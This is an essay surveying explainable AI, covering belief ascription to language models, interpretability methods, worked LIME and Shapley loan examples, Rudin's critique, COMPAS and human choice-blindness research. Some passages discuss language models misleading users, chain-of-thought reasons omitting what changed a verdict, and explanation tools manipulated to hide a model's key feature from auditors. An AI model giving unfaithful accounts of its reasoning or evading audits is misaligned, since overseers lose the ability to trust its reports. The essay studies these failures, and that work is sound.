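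Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider the main theories of what makes an inner state represent something, such as that it carries information about the thing or shares its structure, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. *AI and World Models* (2026) denies that they have beliefs and attributes the contrary impression to a human instinct to see a mind in anything that can hold a conversation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) allows that the intentional stance may be useful for such systems but holds that its usefulness is no evidence that they have real intentional states. Dennett would disagree, because for him having beliefs means being reliably predictable from that stance over a wide range of cases. The dispute is therefore partly about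 what the word "belief" means.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. Dennett defines belief in a similar way, but Chalmers doesn't claim that his definition captures real belief. As Congdon (2025) observes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, this stipulates how to use a new word. It leaves open whether language models really have beliefs and desires, but someone who only wants to explain and predict their behaviour may not need to know.

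Behaviour alone often fits several interpretations, and Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to examine a system's internals as well. Chalmers argues that finding the concepts active in a network is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A *propositional attitude* is a stance towards a statement, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or thinking it 80% likely. The attitude matters as much as the content, because a system that believes members of some group are often denied loans is different from one that has this as a goal.

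The long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and finally the move. Chalmers expects this to take decades, and reviews four existing methods that go part of the way:

- **Causal tracing** finds the activity that matters most to a particular answer. Researchers located the activity behind "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in one model and edited the network to favour Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had not produced a robust belief.
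- **Probing** trains a second, simple classifier to read a fact from a network's activity. In a network trained to play the board game Othello, probes could tell which squares held black tiles. When researchers altered the activity so that a black tile read as white, the network's moves changed to suit a white tile.
- **Sparse autoencoders** find features without being told what to look for. One with 34 million units, applied to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, yielded interpretable features for just under half of them, with Claude doing the interpreting. Most seem to correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and not to whole statements.
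- **Chain of thought** has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The result is already in sentences and may include goals, but it often misstates or omits what led to the answer.

The Othello result is the most convincing, because the researchers altered the supposed belief and the model's behaviour changed to match. But lending is very different from Othello. To train a probe, researchers need to know the true state of affairs, which is easy for a game board and hard for most other things. Apart from written reasoning, these methods also mostly find states that resemble beliefs rather than goals. None can yet reliably show whether a lending system has a goal of refusing some group.

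Chalmers addresses researchers, whereas Zerilli's explanations are for the people a decision affects. They agree that explanations by attitudes are one kind among several. Chalmers thinks that an account of the algorithm will often predict better, but that attitudes can give reasons and generalisations that people can grasp. He also avoids the question of whether machines have minds by counting a thermostat's representations and goals as attitudes in a generalised sense. By that standard even the loan model has attitudes to log, but for a system this small the log would just repeat the mechanistic explanation.

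Beliefs are harder to ascribe to language models than to small classifiers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that they can be much harder to ascribe to language models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what the models seem to believe, and because the models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Chalmers compares such cases to people who half-believe something. The bank's formula treats missed payments the same way every time, so a belief ascribed to it keeps predicting its outputs. A language model that screened the same applications, for example, might weigh missed payments differently after a small change in its instructions, and the belief that explained one refusal might not predict the next.

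The same paper points out that an agent without beliefs can't really mislead anyone. This raises a problem for extending Zerilli's account to language models. If they have no beliefs or goals, even in the thin sense that Dennett and Chalmers allow, then explaining their outputs by beliefs and goals is only a figure of speech. But if they do have them, they may be able to mislead us, so we can't assume their good faith. A bank that let a language model assess loans would have to test whether the model was acting on its stated view of credit risk. For instance, it could keep the application the same, change what it told the model about who would read its reasons, and check whether the verdict changed.

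## Whether an explanation must match the model's inner workings

The claim that a bank's system refuses young people because of their age can predict most of its refusals to them. It is still false if the application form never asks for an age. Many popular explanation tools carry a similar risk because they describe an opaque system using something simpler. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should rely on such descriptions when someone's health or freedom is at stake. Defenders reply that physicists and biologists routinely use falsehoods to explain things.

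An explanation can match a model's outputs without matching its computation. Anyone can measure how closely the outputs agree by running the explanation and the model on the same cases. But the two banks' models have different hidden units and still give every applicant the same score, so a description of the first model's formula would agree perfectly with the second model's outputs and be wrong about how the second model produces them.

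Nobody asks an explanation to match every step of a model's computation. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a climate model that has to calculate factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A program can keep a running product, or it can set up a chain of unfinished multiplications and then work back through it. A scientist who uses the model to explain the climate doesn't need to know which method it uses. People disagree about whether an explanation has to be true at the level of detail it gives. For example, they disagree about whether a model must really use missed payments in the way an explanation describes.

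### Rudin's case against post hoc explanation

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong," using "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, a bank could use it instead of the original. Since it isn't perfect, it misdescribes the original for some inputs. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether they are among those it gets wrong.

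This objection applies to a model meant to stand in for the whole system, but a post hoc explanation can claim much less. "With one missed payment, you would have been approved" is exactly true of the declined applicant. The bank couldn't replace its formula with that sentence, which covers only one case and leaves out nearly everything about the formula, but those omissions don't make the sentence false.

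In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give a version that is easier to defend. They hold that a simpler model of an opaque system is either unfaithful to it or not known to be faithful. This is usually right for a deep network, because people can compare the two models' predictions only on the inputs they try.

Rudin prefers models that people can read, and rejects the common belief that they must be less accurate. For data with meaningful features, such as incomes or numbers of arrests, Rudin finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions, which significantly improved the predictions. By 2018 Rudin had not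 come across a high-stakes task that needed a complete black box.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, points out that many developers see a large advantage for deep networks in tasks such as visual recognition and translation. Deep networks could have that advantage on scans while readable models do as well on loan forms, since the two are different kinds of input. A lender can find out by training both kinds of model and comparing them on the same test set. If the readable model does as well, the lender doesn't need post hoc explanations. Those explanations matter when the readable model does worse, or when an institution is already using a system it can't read.

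### What LIME and Shapley values compute

LIME, the tool that exposed the snow in the wolf photographs, explains one prediction at a time:

1. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by greying out parts of a picture or changing the salary on a loan form.
2. It runs the opaque model on each copy and records the output.
3. It fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original.
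4. It reports the features with the most influence in the linear model.

Suppose we use a stripped-down version to explain why someone with an income of 40, one missed payment and two years at the address gets a loan. The true score is 0.4. For simplicity, we vary only the number of missed payments, using 0, 1 and 2, and weight all the copies equally. The formula takes off nothing for the first missed payment and two points for the second, but the best-fitting straight line takes off one point for each. The line also gives this person a score of about −0.27, so it wrongly predicts a refusal.

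LIME gives close copies more weight, which would reduce the error in the score, but the slope in this example would still be one point. If the copies ran from 0 to 4 missed payments and were again weighted equally, the slope would be 1.6 points. The apparent effect of each missed payment therefore depends on how much the copies differ from the applicant.

The Shapley value method instead starts from a reference case and switches its features, one after another, to the applicant's values. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it switches. Because the credit can depend on the order, the method averages it over all possible orders.

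Suppose the reference is someone with an income of 80, no missed payments and five years at the address, whose score is 5. Neither lowering the income to 40 nor raising the missed payments to three leads to a refusal by itself, but both together do, so whichever change comes second gets the credit. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

The table gives the values for the declined applicant with three references. The middle columns explain the output, counting "approve" as 1 and "decline" as 0, and the last column explains the score.

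| Reference | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Same three features, for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2, −4, −0.6 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 0 | −4, 0, 0 |
| The richer person | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −4, −4, −0.6 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the rows are answers to different contrastive questions. Readers can't tell which question applies unless the report names the reference case. In practice, analysts often average over many reference cases, which makes the contrast even harder to see.

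### What attributions cannot tell an applicant

Even when the reference is stated, Shapley values may not support the conclusion an applicant most wants to draw. To explain the refusal by comparison with A, the method runs the model on the eight possible mixtures of the applicant's features and A's, all of which have either no missed payments or three.

A rival bank might use the same formula but subtract another ten points from anyone with exactly one missed payment. None of the eight mixtures has exactly one missed payment, so the Shapley values are the same at both banks. But with one missed payment, the applicant would score 0.4 at the original bank and get the loan, and would score −9.6 at the rival and be refused. So nobody could work out from the Shapley values alone whether the applicant would get the loan with one missed payment.

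This small proof of impossibility holds even if the rival's rule makes no sense. Someone who knew that the score never falls when a person has fewer missed payments could rule the rival out, and Rudin counts such constraints as a form of interpretability. Adding reference cases with one missed payment would also expose the rule. But a model with 30 features has more than a billion mixtures for a single reference, so software often has to estimate the values from a sample, and an odd rule can affect only mixtures that the software never tries.

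Testing the model directly with one missed payment avoids the problem because it shows definitively how that change affects the prediction, though not how any other change would.

### Páez on truth and understanding

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agrees with Rudin that simplified models are not true to the systems they describe, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. As most philosophers of science use the word, an explanation must be true. Otherwise Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy would still explain the motions of the planets. Páez thinks the truth about an opaque model's decisions is out of reach, so people should stop asking for explanations in this sense and aim for understanding, which can rest on things that are partly false.

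A map of an underground railway helps passengers find their way better by changing the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels. An engineer can likewise use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although that physics is strictly false. Páez wants a simplified model of an AI system to be as faithful as possible and easy enough for its users, and wants its limits to be stated openly. Checking whether a model is easy enough takes experiments, and few had been done. In one that Páez cites, 51 business students solved credit-scoring problems more accurately, faster and with more confidence using a simple decision table than using decision trees or lists of rules.

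The claim that truth is out of reach is too strong. Páez relies partly on the randomness in how developers train and evaluate networks, but a typical classifier's weights stay fixed once it is in use, and anyone with access can run it again. Páez replies that people who try different inputs are only forming generalisations from little evidence. The rival bank example supports this for generalisations, but no generalisation is needed for an input that the computer has actually run.

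The examples also require more truth than Páez's conclusion suggests. The railway map has to show the right lines, stations and interchanges. If the engineer blames a weak cable, the cable must have been weak, even if the theory used to calculate the load is only approximate. Páez himself discusses a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which someone thinks vandals burned down a house when faulty wiring caused the fire. That person doesn't understand the fire at all. So falsehoods can help, but it matters a great deal which parts of the explanation are false.

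### Useful falsehoods in science

Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood in a scientific model an *idealisation*. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. Fleisher uses such cases against what he calls the *rationalization objection*, which he sets out as an argument:

1. The simple model behind an explanation computes a different function from the opaque model.
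2. It sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding.
4. So these explanations give no significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because good scientific models have the same two faults. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that fail to feed. To explain how this sharing could evolve, biologists use a model in which bats reproduce asexually and the population is infinite. Both assumptions are far from true, but they remove complications that would hide how sharing benefits bats in the long run.

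According to Fleisher, idealisations make a model simple enough to grasp, mark some factors as unimportant by setting them to zero, and let people concentrate on the causal pattern they care about. LIME does all of this with its linear model, its greyed-out regions and its focus on small changes. Fleisher admits that a bad model can be simple too, so these features count in LIME's favour only if its models also predict well.

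*SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) illustrates the difference between good and bad idealisations by comparing the ideal gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. The gas law ignores interactions between molecules, which make almost no difference to the behaviour of a gas at low pressure and high temperature. To save computing time, the Dutch model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. The distance road pollution travels greatly affects how much of the pollution each source is responsible for, so the model attributed too much of it to farms and the assumption had to be dropped.

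Sullivan adopts Strevens's rule that an idealisation should distort only what makes no difference to the thing explained. In the declined applicant's case, the statement "Your time at the address had no effect" can pass this test. It is false of the score, which gained 0.4 points from that time, but any stay under 20 years would have led to the same refusal. The straight line through 0, 1 and 2 missed payments fails because it spreads the penalty evenly over two missed payments, when one took nothing off the score and the other took off two points. That difference decides whether the person gets a loan. Sullivan finds that failures of idealisation are common among the leading methods, both those that score features and those that give counterfactual explanations.

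Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, doubt that people can apply such a test to a deep network. Physicists who ignore interactions between molecules know what they are ignoring and roughly when it will matter, but nobody knows how the network turns its input into an output, so nobody can say what a simple model of it leaves out. Fleisher replies that scientists are generally in this position. Biologists, for example, have access to the evolution of bats only through models.

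Researchers can run a network on any input and compare the result with the explanation, whereas they can't rerun the evolution of blood-sharing in bats. This lets them check the network's behaviour independently of the explanation, though only on the inputs they choose. Fleisher has shown that an imperfect explanation can give real understanding. Researchers have to test whether a particular explanation does, and the results so far are poor.

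### How the popular tools do in tests

Sullivan reports a comparison by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method's outputs agreed with the opaque model's nearly 85% of the time, and LIME often scored lower. In another study, Dylan Slack and colleagues made LIME and SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, produce explanations that hid the most important feature. This is a concern when auditing a company that wants to hide something, because the audit may catch accidental errors but miss deliberate ones.

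*Saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network, have a more basic problem. One group of researchers compared the maps for trained networks with maps for networks that had the same layout but random weights. The maps should look quite different, because a random network has learned nothing. *How can we trust opaque systems?* describes the two sets as strikingly similar for most of the methods. A map that looks the same with or without training can't be showing what the network learned. In a second test, shifting all the input data by a constant changed several kinds of map even though the network's predictions stayed the same.

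Rudin gives the example of a picture of a dog, where the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see how similar the map for a wrong label can be.

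The tools also disagree with each other. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they came across conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that they have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust. It proposes letting developers control disagreement while they train a network. This could help if training led to a simpler network that both tools described correctly. But agreement alone is weaker evidence that the tools are right when developers have trained the network to produce it.

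Some of the disagreement may be harmless. The Shapley values for the applicant changed with the reference and with the choice between score and output, but none of them was wrong. An analyst needs to check that the tools are measuring the same quantity before treating a conflict as an error. A difference in what is being measured can't explain the problem with the saliency maps of random networks.

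### Criteria for robust explanations

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Annika Schuster and Florian Boge draw two requirements from these failures. The first, *explanation method robustness*, is that a single method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. The maps that changed with a constant shift show a failure of the first half of this requirement, and the random networks show a failure of the second.

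Their other requirement, *explanatory robustness*, is that different methods with the same goal should agree. For one prediction, they write it as

d(X, φ(X′)) < ε

where X and X′ are the explanations from two methods, φ converts one into the format of the other, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest difference that the purpose allows. The methods must also not agree blindly, by giving the same explanation for cases that differ.

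These requirements would rule out many bad explanations, but a false explanation could still meet them. If two tools never tested a case with one missed payment, both would miss the rival bank's special rule, and they would agree because of the same omission. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, but they regard it as the best check generally available because nobody has the right answer to compare with.

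People know the correct explanation for a small model, so anyone can see the error when a tool misleads people about the loan formula, as the unweighted straight line did. Such a failure is a good reason not to use the tool on a deep network, though success on a small model wouldn't prove that it works on a deep one.

### COMPAS and the explanation by race

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias. According to Rudin, ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, using race, age and criminal history, and inferred from the weight on race that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that this explained ProPublica's own model rather than COMPAS. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the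 data.

We can use the loan formula to check that such a mistake is possible. Suppose all applicants have the same income and the same number of years at their address. Half of those from the north of a city have no missed payments and half have two, while everyone from the south has one. An analyst who can't see the formula fits a linear model with two features, missed payments and district.

| Applicants | Missed payments | Penalty in the formula | Penalty in the analyst's model |
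|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 0 | −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 |
| North | 2 | 2 | −1 + 2 + 1 = 2 |
| South | 1 | 0 | −1 + 1 + 0 = 0 |

The analyst's model starts at −1, then adds one point per missed payment and one more for living in the north. It reproduces every penalty exactly. But the bank's form doesn't ask for the district, so the explanation "You lost a point because you live in the north" is false. The district term corrects the error that arises because a straight line can't represent the free first missed payment.

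This supports Rudin's most important claim, that even perfect agreement in outputs doesn't show which features a model uses. It doesn't show that COMPAS makes no use of race, and Rudin doesn't say that it shows this. To expose the analyst's error, someone would have to find a northerner with one missed payment, because the analyst's model gives that person a one-point penalty that the formula doesn't.

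Zerilli replies that an explanation citing race can still be valuable if it predicts well. This gives journalists and legislators good reason to be interested in the pattern. A tool can harm two groups unequally without having race among its inputs, as the health-care algorithm did. But the same explanation could mislead a defendant who wants to challenge a score. If the lawyer argues that the tool used race, and its makers show that race is not an input, the challenge fails, and a mistake in the defendant's criminal record may go unnoticed.

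Such mistakes are a real possibility, because COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If 1% of the entries were wrong, independently of each other, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error. Only an explanation that is faithful about the inputs would help anyone find such an error.

Zerilli's evidence that two facts largely predict the output of COMPAS comes from a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. They found that a simple model using age and the number of previous convictions predicts *reoffending* about as accurately as COMPAS does, which doesn't show that it predicts COMPAS's output. If two tools are each right about 70 people in 100 but wrong about different people, their predictions differ for 60 of the 100. A defendant therefore couldn't safely use the two-feature model to find out why COMPAS gave a certain score.

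The finding is better evidence for replacing COMPAS than for explaining it. Rudin makes that case with CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of rules. It minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. For data from Broward County, Florida, it produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. Everyone else counts as unlikely to be arrested. The list's rates of correct and incorrect predictions on that data were similar to those of COMPAS.

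COMPAS is also an unusual black box. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. Trade secrecy prevents a faithful explanation in this case, so arguments about whether such explanations are possible don't justify the lack of one.

### The reasons a language model gives

A language model can explain its own output in fluent sentences, which Afroogh and colleagues call *self-explanation*. People find these explanations easy to follow, but the model generates them too, so they need to be tested for faithfulness like any other explanation. Páez describes a less ambitious proposal, "AI rationalization", in which a system gives the kind of plausible account that people invent when they have no access to their real reasons. People may find such an account pleasant to hear, but they shouldn't rely on it to learn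 why the system did something.

Chalmers says that when models write out their reasoning, the text often misstates or omits what led to the answer. A bank could measure this without looking inside the model by having it assess a set of loan forms twice, the second time with a note saying that a senior colleague expects a refusal. Suppose the note changes 30 verdicts, and the model's stated reasons mention it in 12 of them. In the other 18 (60%), the reasons leave out something that changed the answer. The bank would also need to repeat the assessments without the note, because some verdicts might change by chance.

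This test catches only omissions, and only those involving influences that somebody thought to try. It is harder to show that a reason the model stated had no effect. A stated reason can be genuine without being decisive, so removing it from the form may not change the verdict. For the poorer applicant with an income of 10, the loan formula declines with or without the missed payments, even though they account for four of the seven points below zero. Testing the reason on several forms, including some close to the borderline, would give a fairer result.

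### When prediction is enough

A financial adviser who only wants to know which clients a bank is likely to accept can use a false explanation if it predicts well. The adviser makes no claim about how the bank's system works, and can compare the forecasts with the bank's actual decisions. But if the bank starts to attract different applicants, an explanation that relied on a correlation among the old ones may stop predicting well without warning.

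An unfaithful explanation can also raise useful suspicions about a model. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", printed on some images to show the type of equipment. Rudin concedes that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed this. An engineer can then test the suspicion by removing the word and checking whether the prediction changes, so the explanation doesn't have to be right.

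When an explanation is meant to help people make decisions, researchers can measure whether it does. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people worked with an AI system. In one, three kinds of explanation made people better at spotting fake hotel reviews. In the other, where people judged the sentiment of a text, most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already tell. According to the paper's analysis, the researchers could have predicted this before running the study.

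Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for such measurements. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue from a user study that people overtrust explanations that follow the field's own advice on good practice. Conversely, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which also deals with fake reviews, warns that explanations faithful to the model can strike users as opaque or arbitrary, and that the ones they find useful may have little to do with what the model did.

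A person who has to act on the reason for a prediction needs an explanation that matches how the model works, not just one that predicts its output. A judge who combines a risk score with the facts of a case needs to know what the score already includes. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so a judge who assumed that it did might give the crime too little weight. An auditor who certifies that a lender doesn't use a forbidden feature is making a claim about the model, and so is a bank that tells an applicant why it refused a loan. Fleisher defends idealisation, but he agrees that the bank should cite low income only if low income drove the decision.

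How much of a model's inner workings an explanation must match depends on the claim. An applicant told that two fewer missed payments would have led to approval can rely on that at both banks, even though their models have different hidden units. But an engineer who wants to edit one of the models has to know which unit it contains.

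## Whether machines should explain more than people do

A loan officer's stated reason for a refusal may also fail to match what led to it. Applicants, employers and courts accept such reasons without examining the thought process behind them. Some philosophers conclude that a similar kind of reason should be enough when a machine makes the decision.

### The double-standard argument

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), which applied Dennett's intentional stance to decision tools, was partly a reply to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In 2018 the committee called it unacceptable to use a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It accepted that this might delay the use of deep networks. Zerilli and colleagues objected that people are not held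 to this standard. Trial judges decide whether to believe a witness partly from the witness's demeanour, and appeal courts rarely overturn those judgments. A credit officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without noticing it.

In their view, the standard of transparency should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. Parole decisions call for regular independent review whether an official or a program makes them, while a system that recommends films may need only a certificate. They allow a likely exception if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Regulators could then reasonably hold machines to a higher standard to get the best out of them.

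Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to three steps:

1. Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they become more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand this.

By 2022 Zerilli had made parity a presumption, holding that a machine that fills a human office should meet the norms of that office unless there is a reason to treat it differently. Zerilli also points to a similarity between brains and deep networks. The psychologist David Marr had described systems in which so many processes act at once that their interaction "is its own simplest description". If both brains and networks are like this, it makes little sense to demand a full account of one and not the other.

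### How well people know their own reasons

The claim that people are no more transparent than machines draws on a long line of psychological experiments. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson described two surveys they had carried out in shops. In one, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. In the other survey, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also favoured the right-hand side.

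In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Eight such cues raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

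The students' reasons left out a real influence, but that doesn't make every reason false. Of every 20 students who gave the expected answer after learning the pairs, about 10 would have given it anyway, and their mothers' shopping may well have been the cause. There is no way to tell from the experiment which 10 they were. Nisbett and Wilson also tried to choose situations in which people would be wrong, so their results can't show how often people misreport their reasons in general. They add that they largely failed to find such situations, because they were no better than the participants at guessing what would have an influence.

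*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking survey doesn't discredit introspection. It claims that people may be able to observe the process of deciding even if they can't observe its causes, and that critics have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back. Even if this is right, it doesn't help the applicant, who wants to know what caused the refusal.

With a later method, researchers can catch individual people giving reasons for choices they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the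 time (46 of 354), and no more than 26% when later reports were included. Their reasons for the swapped choices were as detailed, confident and emotional as their reasons for real ones. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspect that many people notice the swap and say nothing. They ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people in all, swapped 8 of each person's 30 choices, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person said anything, and participants later identified swaps they hadn't reported. Neither finding is conclusive, because a pupil might widen without the person being aware of a mismatch, and participants identified the swaps only after learning about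 the trick. But if Grassi and colleagues are right, some participants knowingly gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. People would then know their own choices better than the experiment seemed to show, but the reasons they give may be less reliable.

The size of the effect also depends on the task. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate 20 faces on a ten-point scale, then altered three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. When they later learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials.

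These experiments show that people can give detailed and confident reasons that are wrong. They don't measure how often loan officers do this when they have a file, a written policy and a supervisor. Someone choosing between identical stockings has no good reason to report, whereas a loan officer can have an obvious reason to refuse a loan, such as three missed payments.

People can also make a reason true of their later decisions by acting on it. On the *mindshaping* view of self-knowledge, which several philosophers hold, giving a reason commits a person to act on it, and others will criticise them if they don't. An officer who blames missed payments today has a motive to treat the next applicant the same way. In a choice-blindness experiment on political opinions by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, the changed opinions often lasted a week, especially among people who had argued for them.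 Such a commitment makes an officer's future decisions easier to predict, but it doesn't make a false account of the last refusal true. A tool such as LIME describes a model without altering it, so an error in the description will remain until somebody corrects it. But a bank can bind itself as an officer does, by changing its model to fit the reasons it gives.

### Why people ask less of each other

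Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, report three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision makers than from algorithms. They suspected that people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. To test this, they ran three more experiments with about 400 online participants each. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how a human expert or an algorithm makes a certain judgement. Before rating, half had to explain the process in detail, which tends to expose gaps in what people know.

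| Judgement | Human, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge's estimate of the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| A recruiter's view of a video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| A radiologist's reading of a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Having to explain lowered every rating, but it lowered the ratings for humans much more. The gap between judge and algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19.

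Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they themselves would decide and assume that the expert does the same. In another experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending, and others that ordinary people find it very hard. Ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points after the explanation task in the "easy" group but by only 0.48 in the "hard" group. For the algorithm, the two falls did not differ significantly. Asking people to list how they differed from a radiologist reduced the fall in ratings for the radiologist from 1.06 to 0.36.

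This may explain the double standard, but people can hold a justified belief for a bad reason. The ratings also measure perceived rather than actual understanding. Someone who can't describe a judge's reasoning may still predict many of the judge's decisions, which the experiments didn't test. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, suggests a better reason to trust experts: judges reach their position through years of competition. Young adds that a solid record of good decisions would earn an algorithm the same trust, even without an explanation.

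### Hill on different kinds of opacity

Hill rejects the second step of the argument. Even if people can see equally little of how a judge and a network decide, the hidden processes may not be equally dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and comparatively safe. AI systems change fast and differ in their data and goals. In Hill's extreme example, an AI follows its instructions in a strange way that no human official would, by turning the universe into paper clips. A more ordinary worry is that opaque systems will discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways, while human prejudice takes familiar forms. Hill would demand as much explanation from people if their minds varied as much as AI systems do, and so denies that there is a double standard.

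An applicant can learn more from a reason given by a person than from the same reason given by an opaque model. For example, the rival bank took ten points from anyone with exactly one missed payment, although "Missed payments count against you" is a fair summary of its formula for most applicants. If a loan officer gave this reason, an applicant could rule out such an odd exception, because everybody knows roughly how lenders think. An applicant given the same reason by an opaque model could rule out much less.

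A defender of parity can reply that Hill has shown a need for more testing, and that explanation is only one way to test. The rival bank could find its odd rule by running thousands of made-up forms, without explaining a single refusal. Some models are also more stable than people. A credit formula stays the same until somebody changes it, while an officer's judgment varies from day to day. And a prejudice that most officers share is predictable, but it still harms the people it affects. However, testers find only the faults that their test cases trigger, and a large network can fail in ways that nobody thought to test. Hill's argument is therefore much stronger for large networks than for small scoring models.

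### Two situations that call for more

Kasirzadeh and the philosopher Mario Günther defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. One is when a consequential decision goes wrong because of how engineers designed the system, and their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610. Explained from the intentional stance, the stability system believed, because of its faulty sensor, that the aircraft was climbing, and decided to push the nose down. This explanation leaves out that the designers had let the system depend on a single sensor, which anyone trying to prevent another crash needs to know.

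Human behaviour sometimes calls for such an explanation too. When a neurological disorder makes someone shout insults, we cite the disorder, not a wish to offend. But scientists know far less about how a brain produces beliefs than engineers know about how they built a program, and engineers can redesign the program. Günther and Kasirzadeh add a premise they think their opponents accept, that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. Algorithms can be made more transparent than people, so they conclude that we should by default demand more transparency from algorithms.

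Their other case is a system that works well but uses features nobody can interpret. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures, and its decisive feature is calculated by multiplying and dividing powers of the colour values of several pixels. No everyday belief corresponds to this quantity, so they conclude that the intentional stance doesn't apply and that the system can only be explained in terms of its design.

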